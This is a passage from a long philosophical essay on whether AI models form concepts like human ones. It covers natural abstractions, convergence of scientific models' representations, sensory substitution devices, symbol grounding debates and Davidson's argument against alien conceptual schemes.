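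The essay then lists other differences that a defender of the hypothesis would have to make exceptions for. Someone from an island without computers has no concept of a laptop, and a tarantula's brain is too small for the concept of Bulgaria. With all these exceptions, the hypothesis is only that systems with similar senses, surroundings, brains and goals will have similar concepts, which is close to saying that identical systems have identical concepts.

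To show that goals matter by themselves, the essay describes a simple game. The board has six rows of six squares, each black or white at random. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, A could store a separate instruction for each square in each colour, or 72 in all. With little memory, A can manage with four:

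| | White square | Black square |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | Flip it | Move on |
| Bottom half | Move on | Flip it |

To use the shorter program, A needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Player B gets points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle four-by-four block, so B needs "outer rim" and "middle".

Each half of the board has 10 rim squares and 8 middle ones, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help you work out whether it is on the rim, and vice versa. A board that is perfect for A would earn B 18 points out of 36, the same as an average random board. A and B organise the board in very different ways even though they have the same senses and the same information.

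The game is a poor model of the world, though, because its squares start at random and never affect one another, so no summary of one part of the board predicts anything about another. The game shows that goals determine concepts when the world has no structure for a learner to find. One commenter on the essay pointed out that if A and B played on the same board, A would need the idea of a rim to predict what B would do next.

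### Coloured glass and radio waves

Wentworth replied in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural* that to converge on the same concepts, two systems need mostly the same surroundings, but not the same senses, constraints or goals. The more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People can't see infrared light, microwaves or radio waves, but the concepts of all three became useful as human capabilities grew. Weaker systems will use only some of the natural abstractions, and weaker systems with similar senses will tend to use the same ones.

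The history of these discoveries fits this reply fairly well. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel split sunlight with a prism and put a thermometer just beyond the red end of the spectrum, where he could see no light, and the temperature rose. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism led physicists to expect what we now call radio waves, and in the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz detected them by the tiny sparks they caused across a gap in a loop of wire. Both men used an instrument to turn something people can't sense into something they can see.

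A system with a black-and-white camera could do much the same by holding red glass in front of the lens. Blue things would go dark, while red things would hardly change. Maxwell used this idea in 1861 to produce a colour picture from three black-and-white photographs taken through red, green and blue filters.

It is less clear that such a system would form the concept of blue. With better filters, it would find that light varies smoothly in wavelength and that nothing in the light marks where blue stops and green starts. Human eyes also treat some different lights as the same, as in the test for a fourth kind of cone. The system would probably form the concept of wavelength, but it would have to study people to learn which lights they call blue. Another commenter on the essay similarly said that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre isn't.

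So Wentworth's reply works better for the concepts of physics than for many everyday ones. It also concerns information and organisation rather than experience. Herschel, for example, learned that there was light beyond the red end of the spectrum without learning what it would be like to see it.

### What would count against the hypothesis

The condition about capability could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. Whenever two systems fail to share a concept, a defender can say that one of them isn't capable enough yet. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure capability separately before comparing the systems' concepts, for example by testing how well each system predicts events and achieves goals across many kinds of task.

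For Wentworth, the clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be systems with general-purpose abilities that failed to converge on the same concepts because they had different goals or had learned under different pressures. The claim that these concepts are discrete would be wrong if capable systems used a continuum of slightly different ones. A mind could in principle simulate every particle instead of using natural abstractions, but this would take exponentially more computing or data, so Wentworth expects nearly all highly capable systems to use the abstractions in practice.

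The discovery of radio is weak evidence for convergence, because only one species has made it, and the people involved had similar brains and read one another's work. A good test needs at least two learners that differ in the relevant way and haven't copied from each other.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a less ambitious alternative. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which were extinct marine reptiles, evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast. On this view, minds likewise form the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings. The agreement is real but may disappear if a system is built or trained differently, just as jellyfish also live in the sea but have very different bodies from sharks. The two hypotheses make different predictions about learners that differ in design or training, so comparing such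 learners can help to choose between them.

### Seeing with the back

The same person can also receive one kind of information through different senses. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a dental chair with 400 vibrating points in its back, arranged in a square and connected to a television camera. Each point vibrated according to how bright its part of the picture was. After practice, blind people could recognise a cup, a telephone or a familiar face, and describe how objects were arranged on a table. At first they felt patterns on their backs, but once they had learned to move the camera themselves, they reported perceiving objects in front of them.

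A later device, Peter Meijer's vOICe, turns pictures into sound. It scans each picture from left to right in about a second, playing higher parts at a higher pitch and brighter parts more loudly. A line that slopes upwards from left to right becomes a rising note, and two level lines become a steady chord. In 2012 Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues reported that some people blind from birth had learned to read the letters on an eye chart with it, and that their visual acuity scored above the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness.

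These devices provide much less than ordinary sight, even when users can read an eye chart with them. They take many hours of training, and a busy street contains far more than a person can follow through a patch of skin or a one-second sound. The basic versions also leave out colour. Some of Bach-y-Rita's users were disappointed when they made out a loved one's face, because the pattern gave them none of the feeling they had expected.

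Philosophers disagree about what the successful use of sensory substitution devices shows. Users can often recognise things they weren't trained on, which suggests to some that touch and hearing feed into a single sense of space, as Gareth Evans thought. Others, including Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray, compare using a device to reading, which still relies on a learned code after the reader stops noticing the letters.

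The chair preserves the layout of the picture, so things that are close together in the picture touch the back close together. This gives its users much of the structure. The vOICe turns left and right into earlier and later, and its users still learn where things are, so it is better evidence than the chair that knowledge of layout doesn't depend on one particular format.

The results are good evidence that eyes are not the only possible source of this information. They are weaker support for Wentworth, because a sighted engineer chose what the camera would pick up and how to encode it, and sighted trainers told the users what the objects were. In reply to the example of the person who can only smell, one commenter noted that people who are both deaf and blind can learn the concepts other people have. This is also weaker support for Wentworth, because they learn from people who already have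 those concepts. In Tadoma, for instance, they understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat.

### Molecules as text and as shapes

Chemists can describe a molecule to a computer as a line of text, called a SMILES string, or as a list of its atoms with three coordinates for each. The SMILES string for ethanol is "CCO", which stands for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a row, with the hydrogens left out. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, some of which take strings and others coordinates. They also included protein models and three general language models. They gave the models up to 50,000 structures at a time from five collections and compared the resulting representations in four ways.

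| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour alignment | Whether two models agree about each item's closest neighbours and how similar they are |
| Distance correlation | Whether the distances between all pairs of items follow the same pattern in both models |
| Information imbalance | How well closeness in one model predicts closeness in the other |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many separate numbers a model's representations really need |

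Information imbalance is useful because it can differ in the two directions between a pair of models. To measure it from model A to model B, researchers find each item's nearest neighbour in A, then check where that neighbour ranks in B by closeness to the item. The imbalance is twice the average rank divided by the number of items. With 1,000 molecules, if A's nearest neighbours rank 50th in B on average, the imbalance from A to B is 0.1. If B's nearest neighbours rank 400th in A on average, the imbalance from B to A is 0.8. A score near 0 means that the first model contains nearly all the information in the second, and a score near 1 means that it contains almost none of it. In this example, A contains most of B's information, but B contains little of A's.

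Models that took the same kind of input agreed strongly about small molecules. String models and coordinate models agreed less with each other, though still more than image and text models do in the best published figures. An earlier version of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, which covered 49 models, described the agreement across kinds of input as "modest" for molecules and materials. For proteins, agreement between sequence models and structure models was nearly twice as strong as the best result for small molecules.

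The string and coordinate models had much the same information in different codes, like some of Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks. A string specifies which atoms are bonded, and a molecule's most stable shape depends largely on its bonds. Nearly all the small molecules in this test were close to that shape, and Edamadaka and colleagues give this as the reason for the agreement.

A model also has to be able to use the encoding it receives. Language models given SMILES strings agreed with the coordinate models about as well as the specialised string models did. But when one of them, Qwen3, received the coordinates as text, its representations were close to noise. It described the chemical formula in its input as a faulty SMILES string and then started counting atoms.

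### Better models, closer agreement?

Edamadaka and colleagues also found that the better a model was at predicting the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model, Meta's UMA Medium. This looks like the convergence among capable learners that Wentworth predicts, but only among models that took coordinates as input and had learned to predict energy. The result doesn't show that models with different inputs grow more alike as they improve.

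In a similar test on small molecules, one model, MACE-OFF, didn't fit the trend. It predicted the molecules' energies well, but its representations were unlike those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its solution works only for a narrow range of chemistry. They cite separate evidence that the model at the centre of the trend does much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied set of molecules. Tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis need this kind of independent check on capability, because otherwise such an explanation could be just a convenient excuse.

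They describe two ways models fail to converge on a good representation. On materials like those in their training data, weaker models each captured different information, and two models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than two with the same design but different data. On large molecules unlike anything most of the models had been trained on, nearly all of them did badly but captured almost the same information, and models with similar designs were most alike.

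The second kind of failure matters for all such comparisons, because models can agree by missing the same things. Two people without their glasses may agree that a distant sign is a grey blur. High agreement is evidence that models have captured the same features of the world only if they also make good predictions.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, raise further doubts. The researchers didn't correct the trend for chance agreement, which can rise with model size. Many proteins in the collection are also close relatives with similar sequences and shapes, which may explain the protein result. If most of a protein's 25 nearest neighbours out of 50,000 are its relatives, a sequence model and a structure model could agree by recognising families, without capturing anything deeper about how proteins fold.

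### Different concepts from the same atoms

Models can differ a good deal even when they take the same kind of input. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, studied four models that predict energies and forces from atoms' positions. They tried to reconstruct each model's representations from another's. An error of 0 meant perfect reconstruction, and an error of about 1 meant failure. The average error was 0.66 when they used one linear formula for all the atoms, and 0.37 when they used a separate formula for each small neighbourhood of similar atoms. For four versions of a single design that had learned from different data, the average error with one formula for all the atoms was 0.31.

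Chorna and colleagues don't find the differences surprising. A model needs to represent whatever determines the energy, but training does little to restrict what else it represents. Two models could therefore share that part of their representations and still be hard to reconstruct from each other. This is compatible with Wentworth's hypothesis if the shared part contains the natural abstractions, but somebody would have to show that it does.

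Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven models directly, using each atom's similarity to 100 reference atoms. All seven put elements from the same column of the periodic table, such as fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine, near one another, but a network with random connections did not. The models could learn this grouping without being given the periodic table because an element's column affects how its atoms bond, and so affects the energies the models learn to predict.

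The seven models agreed much less about individual atoms. The overlap between their lists of nearest neighbours was always below 0.38, and it was near zero when Li and Walsh compared the Orb models with models designed to take account of rotation. Edamadaka and colleagues, however, had found strong agreement between some Orb models and one of those models. Shi and colleagues point out that Edamadaka's team averaged over all the atoms in a structure, while Li and Walsh compared single atoms, and that the two teams used different measures and materials. Averaging may have hidden disagreements about where each atom sits. *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, by Kakar, presents the seven-model result as support for the Platonic hypothesis, which is fair for the families of elements but not for individual atoms.

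Astronomy offers a test with less similar inputs. A telescope image shows a galaxy's shape and brightness, while a spectrum shows how much light it gives off at each wavelength. Both depend on a few properties of the galaxy, such as its distance and the mass of its stars. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested eleven families of models without extra training in astronomy. Models whose representations were better for estimating these properties also agreed more about which galaxies to represent as close neighbours, even when one model received images and the other spectra. Agreement about the overall arrangement of the galaxies did not show the same trend. This is nearly the reverse of what Li and Walsh found for atoms, where the broad arrangement matched better than the neighbours did.

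## Whether a thinker with no senses could mean what we mean

Even a model that receives only galaxy spectra or strings of chemical symbols takes in something from the world. Most philosophers in the tradition from Aristotle to Hume would have said that a thinker that takes in nothing could not exist. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, and that images come from perception. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the mind that wasn't first in the senses. In 1754 Étienne Bonnot de Condillac imagined a marble statue that gains its senses one at a time, beginning with smell. The statue has no mental life until it smells a rose, and then its mental life consists entirely of that scent.

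According to Hume's copy principle, a creature that had never had a sensation or feeling would have no ideas, because it would have nothing to copy. Hume reasoned similarly about the self. When he looked inside himself, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and he thought that nothing of him would remain if death removed them all.

### A man floating in the dark

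The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) had defended the opposite view, in a thought experiment that Chalmers (2023) quotes in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* A man comes into existence fully grown, floating in air that he can't feel, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would be certain that he existed, but would not affirm that he had limbs or that anything existed outside him.

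The floating man still has eyes, so perhaps he could imagine a colour. David Chalmers argues that there could also be pure thinkers, who lack even the capacity to sense. His *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) holds that such a thinker would have no sensory or bodily experience but could still have the experience of thinking. It could think about itself, about mathematics and logic, and perhaps about what an external world might be like. It could at most partly understand redness or how to ride a bicycle. For example, it could conceive of a family of properties arranged in a ring by similarity, as hues are, without knowing what any of them looked like.

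The floating man thought experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Anyone who imagines being the man has had senses for years, and may be attributing thoughts to him that he couldn't have formed. Hume would add that the man must be certain of something, and that his mind doesn't yet contain anything to be certain of. A better argument for Chalmers comes from logic. "Not" and "if" don't seem to be copies of any sensation, and someone can understand these words by knowing how to reason with them. If a thinker had that ability built in, it could work out a good deal of mathematics without any senses.

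A thinker with no senses would have trouble thinking about any particular thing other than itself. It could wonder whether there were planets, but it couldn't think about Venus in particular, because nothing would connect it to Venus. At best, it could pick out other things by their relation to itself, with a thought such as "whatever made me".

Chalmers also points out that models trained on both images and text only sometimes outperform text-only models at tasks both can do, and he counts this as some evidence that thinking doesn't need sensing. It isn't strong evidence, because people with senses wrote the text, and a defender of Aquinas could say that everything in the model was first in their senses.

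This is also why a text-only model isn't a pure thinker. It takes in text, and the causal history of that text leads back to red things such as tomatoes and sunsets. The model may therefore be able to mean something by "red" even if a pure thinker could not.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where looking up one string of unfamiliar shapes leads only to other strings. He thought a computer program that manipulates symbols is in the same position. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his statement of the symbol grounding problem: how could a system's symbols have meanings of their own, rather than ones "parasitic on the meanings in our heads"? He proposed connecting some symbols to the senses, through stored traces of how things look and detectors for the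 features that distinguish one kind of thing from another.

Not every word would need such a connection. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, treats a dictionary as a network in which each word points to the words it helps to define. Suppose a dictionary defines "red" as the colour of blood, "blood" as the red liquid in the body, "scarlet" as a bright red, and "ruby" as a scarlet stone. A reader who knows all the other words in these definitions still can't learn these four from them, because "red" and "blood" define each other. But a reader who learns either "red" or "blood" outside the dictionary can work out the other three from their definitions. The paper's aim was to find the smallest set of words that breaks every such loop in a real dictionary, and those words would have the same role as Locke's simple ideas.

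Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the worry to language models. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which relates the marks to something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place.

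The octopus handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it can get by with praise. But then a bear appears, and the islander asks what to do with only a stick. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail to help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. They put the plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. According to their slides, reproduced in the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, one of its replies was that the bear was chasing it.

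Current models give sensible advice about bears because they have learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange, including books on bears. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore considers an octopus that never makes a mistake that would give it away. Its messages may still seem meaningless until a person reads them, so the fluency of today's models doesn't settle whether their words are about anything. Specialists are also divided, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

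### Postage stamps

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume rather than show that meaning depends on reference. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though no such thing exists. They can also reason that a king of San Francisco would presumably live somewhere nice. Even "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from the stamps people have encountered. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and we would know what they were. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

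On this view, the meaning of a concept is its role among other concepts. For example, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately, and most people who use it can say little more about what force is. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains evidence of these roles because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, much as the moon's movements contain evidence of gravity. Finding out whether a particular model has learned the roles then requires experiments, because knowing that it was trained to predict words doesn't settle the question.

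In a text-only model, "red" has much of the role it has for people. The model puts red nearer to pink than to green, associates it with blood and stop signs, and can infer that a scarlet coat is a red one. But people also use the concept when they look at things. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a customer hands a shopkeeper a slip that says "five red apples". The shopkeeper finds "red" on a chart, looks at the colour sample beside it, and picks out apples that match. A text-only model can discuss the chart but can't match apples to the sample. On this account, the model has part of our meaning, and so does a person born blind. Piantadosi and Hill accept this. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they note that "water" already had meaning before chemists discovered that it was H₂O.

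The meaning of some words may consist entirely in their role. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest this is true of "and", so a model that has learned its role means exactly what we do by the word. "Red" is different because it is supposed to apply to some things in the world and not others, and its role may not be enough to determine which.

The colour ratings in the first section would have fitted four villages equally well. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928, in a discussion of Bertrand Russell's philosophy, that the problem is worse. If we can define "close" however we like, any four coins will fit the pattern too, so when something fits it, we learn only that there are at least four things. Piantadosi and Hill say that someone can work out what a concept refers to if it has the right relations to other concepts. That works for "postage stamp" if "letter" and "pay" already refer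 to something, but it can't work for every word at once.

One could also deny that our own words connect to the world in the way the problem assumes. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, argues that the success of language models shows that words get their meaning from what they help to generate, including more words, mental images and coordinated action. If so, a model's "red" and ours would work on the same principle but still differ in meaning, because ours leads to images and to braking at traffic lights, while a text-only model's leads only to more text. It is also hard to explain why people brake at the right moment without mentioning that the light is red.

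### Ants in the sand

Another reply is that meaning does depend on reference, but reference is easy to achieve. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two appearances of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants at a picnic happen to trace it in the sand, and a student called Luke sends it in a text message. The ants have not said anything about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this result.

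Like the ants, Luke knows nothing about Peano that would help him refer to the man. He has read one sentence about Peano, which was wrong, and his only substantial belief about him is actually true of Gödel. Luke's word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. The philosopher Saul Kripke described such chains in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, and Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains how they let a speaker be badly wrong about a thing and still talk about it. In the same way, Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one.

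Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Bender and Koller misdescribe what a language model receives. They say it receives strings of symbols whose history connects them to things, whether or not the model has access to that history. On this account the model's "red" could refer to the same colour as ours, because the model got the word from writers whose use of it goes back to people who looked at red things. The model would not need to have seen red, just as Luke did not need to have met Peano to refer to him.

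Their own example of an isolated speaker is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. The comparison is helpful, but some of our confidence in Izzy may come from knowing that he is a human who wants to get out.

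Kripke thought that a borrowed name keeps its reference only if the borrower intends to use it as the lender did. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name no longer refers to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't have such intentions. They imagine Sita, who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. What she said seems false, even though everyone else would naturally have understood her words in the sense that made them true. Her intention determined what "bat" meant. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines what its "bat" or "red" means, so those words mean nothing.

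They give several reasons for denying that models have the right intentions. One is that a model turns "bat" into the same list of numbers in either sense, but this is true only of the first step. As the model processes the rest of the sentence, its internal states for the word come to depend on the context, so those for "red" in "the firm is in the red" will differ from those in "the door is red". Another reason is that the same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers shows that they came from language. But nothing in the pulses that reach a nerve cell deep in the brain shows whether they began in the eye or the ear, and people can still mean things by their words.

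Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require some intention, provided a small child could have it, and they leave open whether models do. They also distinguish what a word refers to from what the system producing it refers to. A photocopy of a letter about a red door is about a red door, even though the photocopier isn't thinking about doors. Similarly, a chain of speakers may give the word "red" in a model's output the same reference as ours, but it would still be unclear whether anything inside the model is about red.

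### Learning from being wrong

Coelho Mollo and Millière address internal states, starting from theories of how a brain state can be about something. On these theories, a state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning preserved the state because it carried that information. Smoke carries information about fire but, like the tree rings in the first section, doesn't represent anything, partly because it can't be in error. Smoke without a fire isn't a mistake. Some nerve cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did. Responding to edges is therefore their function, and they are in error when they respond where there is no edge.

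A text-only model is linked to the world through the people who wrote its text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this indirectness disqualifies the link. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. The condition about selection history is harder to meet, because training to predict the next word seems to give a model's states only the function of predicting words.

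Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is the further training that chatbots receive. People compare several answers to the same question and rank them, partly for truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. This process preserves internal states that help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in narrow cases. A network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello developed states that tracked the position of the pieces, presumably because that was the best way to predict the next legal move.

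Suppose a text-only model has an internal state that is active when it processes sentences about red things. The state carries information about which things are red, because the colours writers mention usually depend on the colours things have. Suppose also that during later training, people preferred answers that called stop signs red over answers that called them green, and the state survived because it helped the model give the preferred answers. On this account, the state is about red. If the model then says that ripe limes are red, it has made a mistake about limes rather than merely produced an unusual sentence.

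When people train a model by rewarding its answers, they reward what they believe, which is sometimes false. Suppose everyone believes an ancient statue was white, but its sculptor painted it red. The training would favour "white". One could say that the model has a false belief about the statue, or that its internal state worked as it should, because its function was to track what people call red. These descriptions differ only where people are wrong, and the training doesn't help us decide between them in those cases. The network that learned colours from positions in a database had a similar ambiguity. Children also learn colour words from fallible adults, but they can look at things for themselves.

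*The Vector Grounding Problem* welcomes an odd consequence of its account, that adding senses needn't help a model's states be about the world. It imagines a device that records everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network's words would have rich links to sights and movements, yet it would have learned from a stored record just as a text model does. On this account, neither seeing pixels nor passing instructions to a separate system that moves a robot is enough to make a model's states about apples. A follow-up blog post to the paper says that some newer robot models are better candidates, because their training rewards them for making the right things happen.

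None of these accounts implies that the model knows what red looks like. Its "red" could refer to the right colour, as Mary's did in her black-and-white room, and play much of the right role, even if there is nothing it is like for the model to process the word. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) makes a similar division by comparing language to a codebook. Words are entries in a shared book, text reveals how the entries are related, and the senses supply what each person finds under an entry. The comparison is useful as long as we don't assume that what a person finds there is the word's meaning. Wittgenstein imagined that everyone had a box with something called a "beetle" in it, and that nobody could look into anyone else's. People could use the word well even if the boxes held different things, or nothing.

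### A language nobody could translate

The accounts so far concern how close a machine's meaning comes to ours. A machine's concepts might also be wholly different from ours, but Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can make no sense of such a set of concepts.

Davidson began by tying concepts to languages. If two people can translate everything the other says, they have the same conceptual scheme, so a wholly different scheme would need a language we couldn't translate at all. But treating noises as a language means taking them to express beliefs and wishes, and we can't say which beliefs without translating. Davidson also rejected the idea that the speakers' sentences could be mostly true but untranslatable, because he thought we can't understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. We understand what it is for "Schnee ist weiss"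 to be true because it is true if and only if snow is white, and stating this translates the sentence.

An unintelligible signal alone doesn't refute him. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents, after establishing that both were machines, switched from English to sounds like those of an old modem. No listener could follow them, but they had only changed code, and anyone with the key could have turned the sounds back into English.

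Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's reasoning would let people rule out any concepts beyond their own grasp. In a community whose members never develop past a mental age of nine, someone might argue, as Davidson does, that nobody could have concepts the community can't translate. This would be wrong, because we have such concepts. So Davidson's argument gives a good reason to think we couldn't recognise a wholly alien language as a language, but a much weaker reason to think there couldn't be one.

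With a machine, we also have evidence other than its speech. If a system kept forecasting the weather correctly and nobody could make sense of its internal states, its success would suggest that those states represented something. Davidson could answer that we must have understood the forecasts to check them. That is true, but it makes this a case of partial translation, in which we understand the forecasts but not the reasons behind them.

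Wittgenstein seems to raise a different obstacle when he says that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Just before this, he describes a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions who has mastered the language but still can't understand the people. He is usually read as saying that words get their sense from a way of life. We might translate each of the lion's sentences and still have no idea why it said them. This is doubtful for actual lions, since they get hungry and look after their young, as people do. A text-only model is nearly the opposite case. It uses our words but doesn't share our way of life, so if it said it was starving, it would be harder to understand than a lion that asked for meat.

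### Partial failure

Davidson also considered languages that we can translate only in part. He argued that to interpret anyone, we have to assume they are right about most things, because otherwise we couldn't work out what their words mean. We can then treat any remaining disagreement as a difference in either beliefs or concepts. If your friend calls a passing ketch a yawl (the two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands), they may have misjudged the mast's position or may use "yawl" for both. Likewise, if a model calls copper coins red, it may be wrong about coins or have a slightly wider concept of red. Davidson concluded that partial translation would not give us a clear case of a different conceptual scheme.

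But a difference can be serious even if nobody can say whether to call it a difference of belief or of concept. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, one of Davidson's targets, later gave the example of eighteenth-century chemists who explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. When Joseph Priestley wrote of breathing "dephlogisticated air", a modern reader can tell that he was breathing oxygen. But no single modern term can replace "phlogiston" everywhere without making nonsense of some of what Priestley said. Kuhn's answer to Davidson was that one can learn a language without being able to translate it. Historians learn what "phlogiston" meant by learning the theory, roughly as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's games.

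Because we can translate what Priestley says about candles, mice and glass jars, we can notice the part of his language that doesn't translate. Similarly, researchers could tell that the network trained on wrongly labelled pictures was relying on patterns we can't see because it agreed with people about most ordinary photographs. A partly alien concept is therefore much easier to recognise than a wholly alien one, but it could still matter a great deal if the thinker's judgements depended mostly on the untranslatable part.

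Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that language models have concepts of this kind, because their training is unlike anything that has shaped a human mind. A text-only model's words would give little sign of such concepts. Training pushes the model to use "red" where people would, so its sentences about red will nearly always translate. But an internal state behind the word might also respond to things that no human language groups with red. To find out, researchers would have to change that state and see which of the model's answers changed, including answers unrelated to colour.
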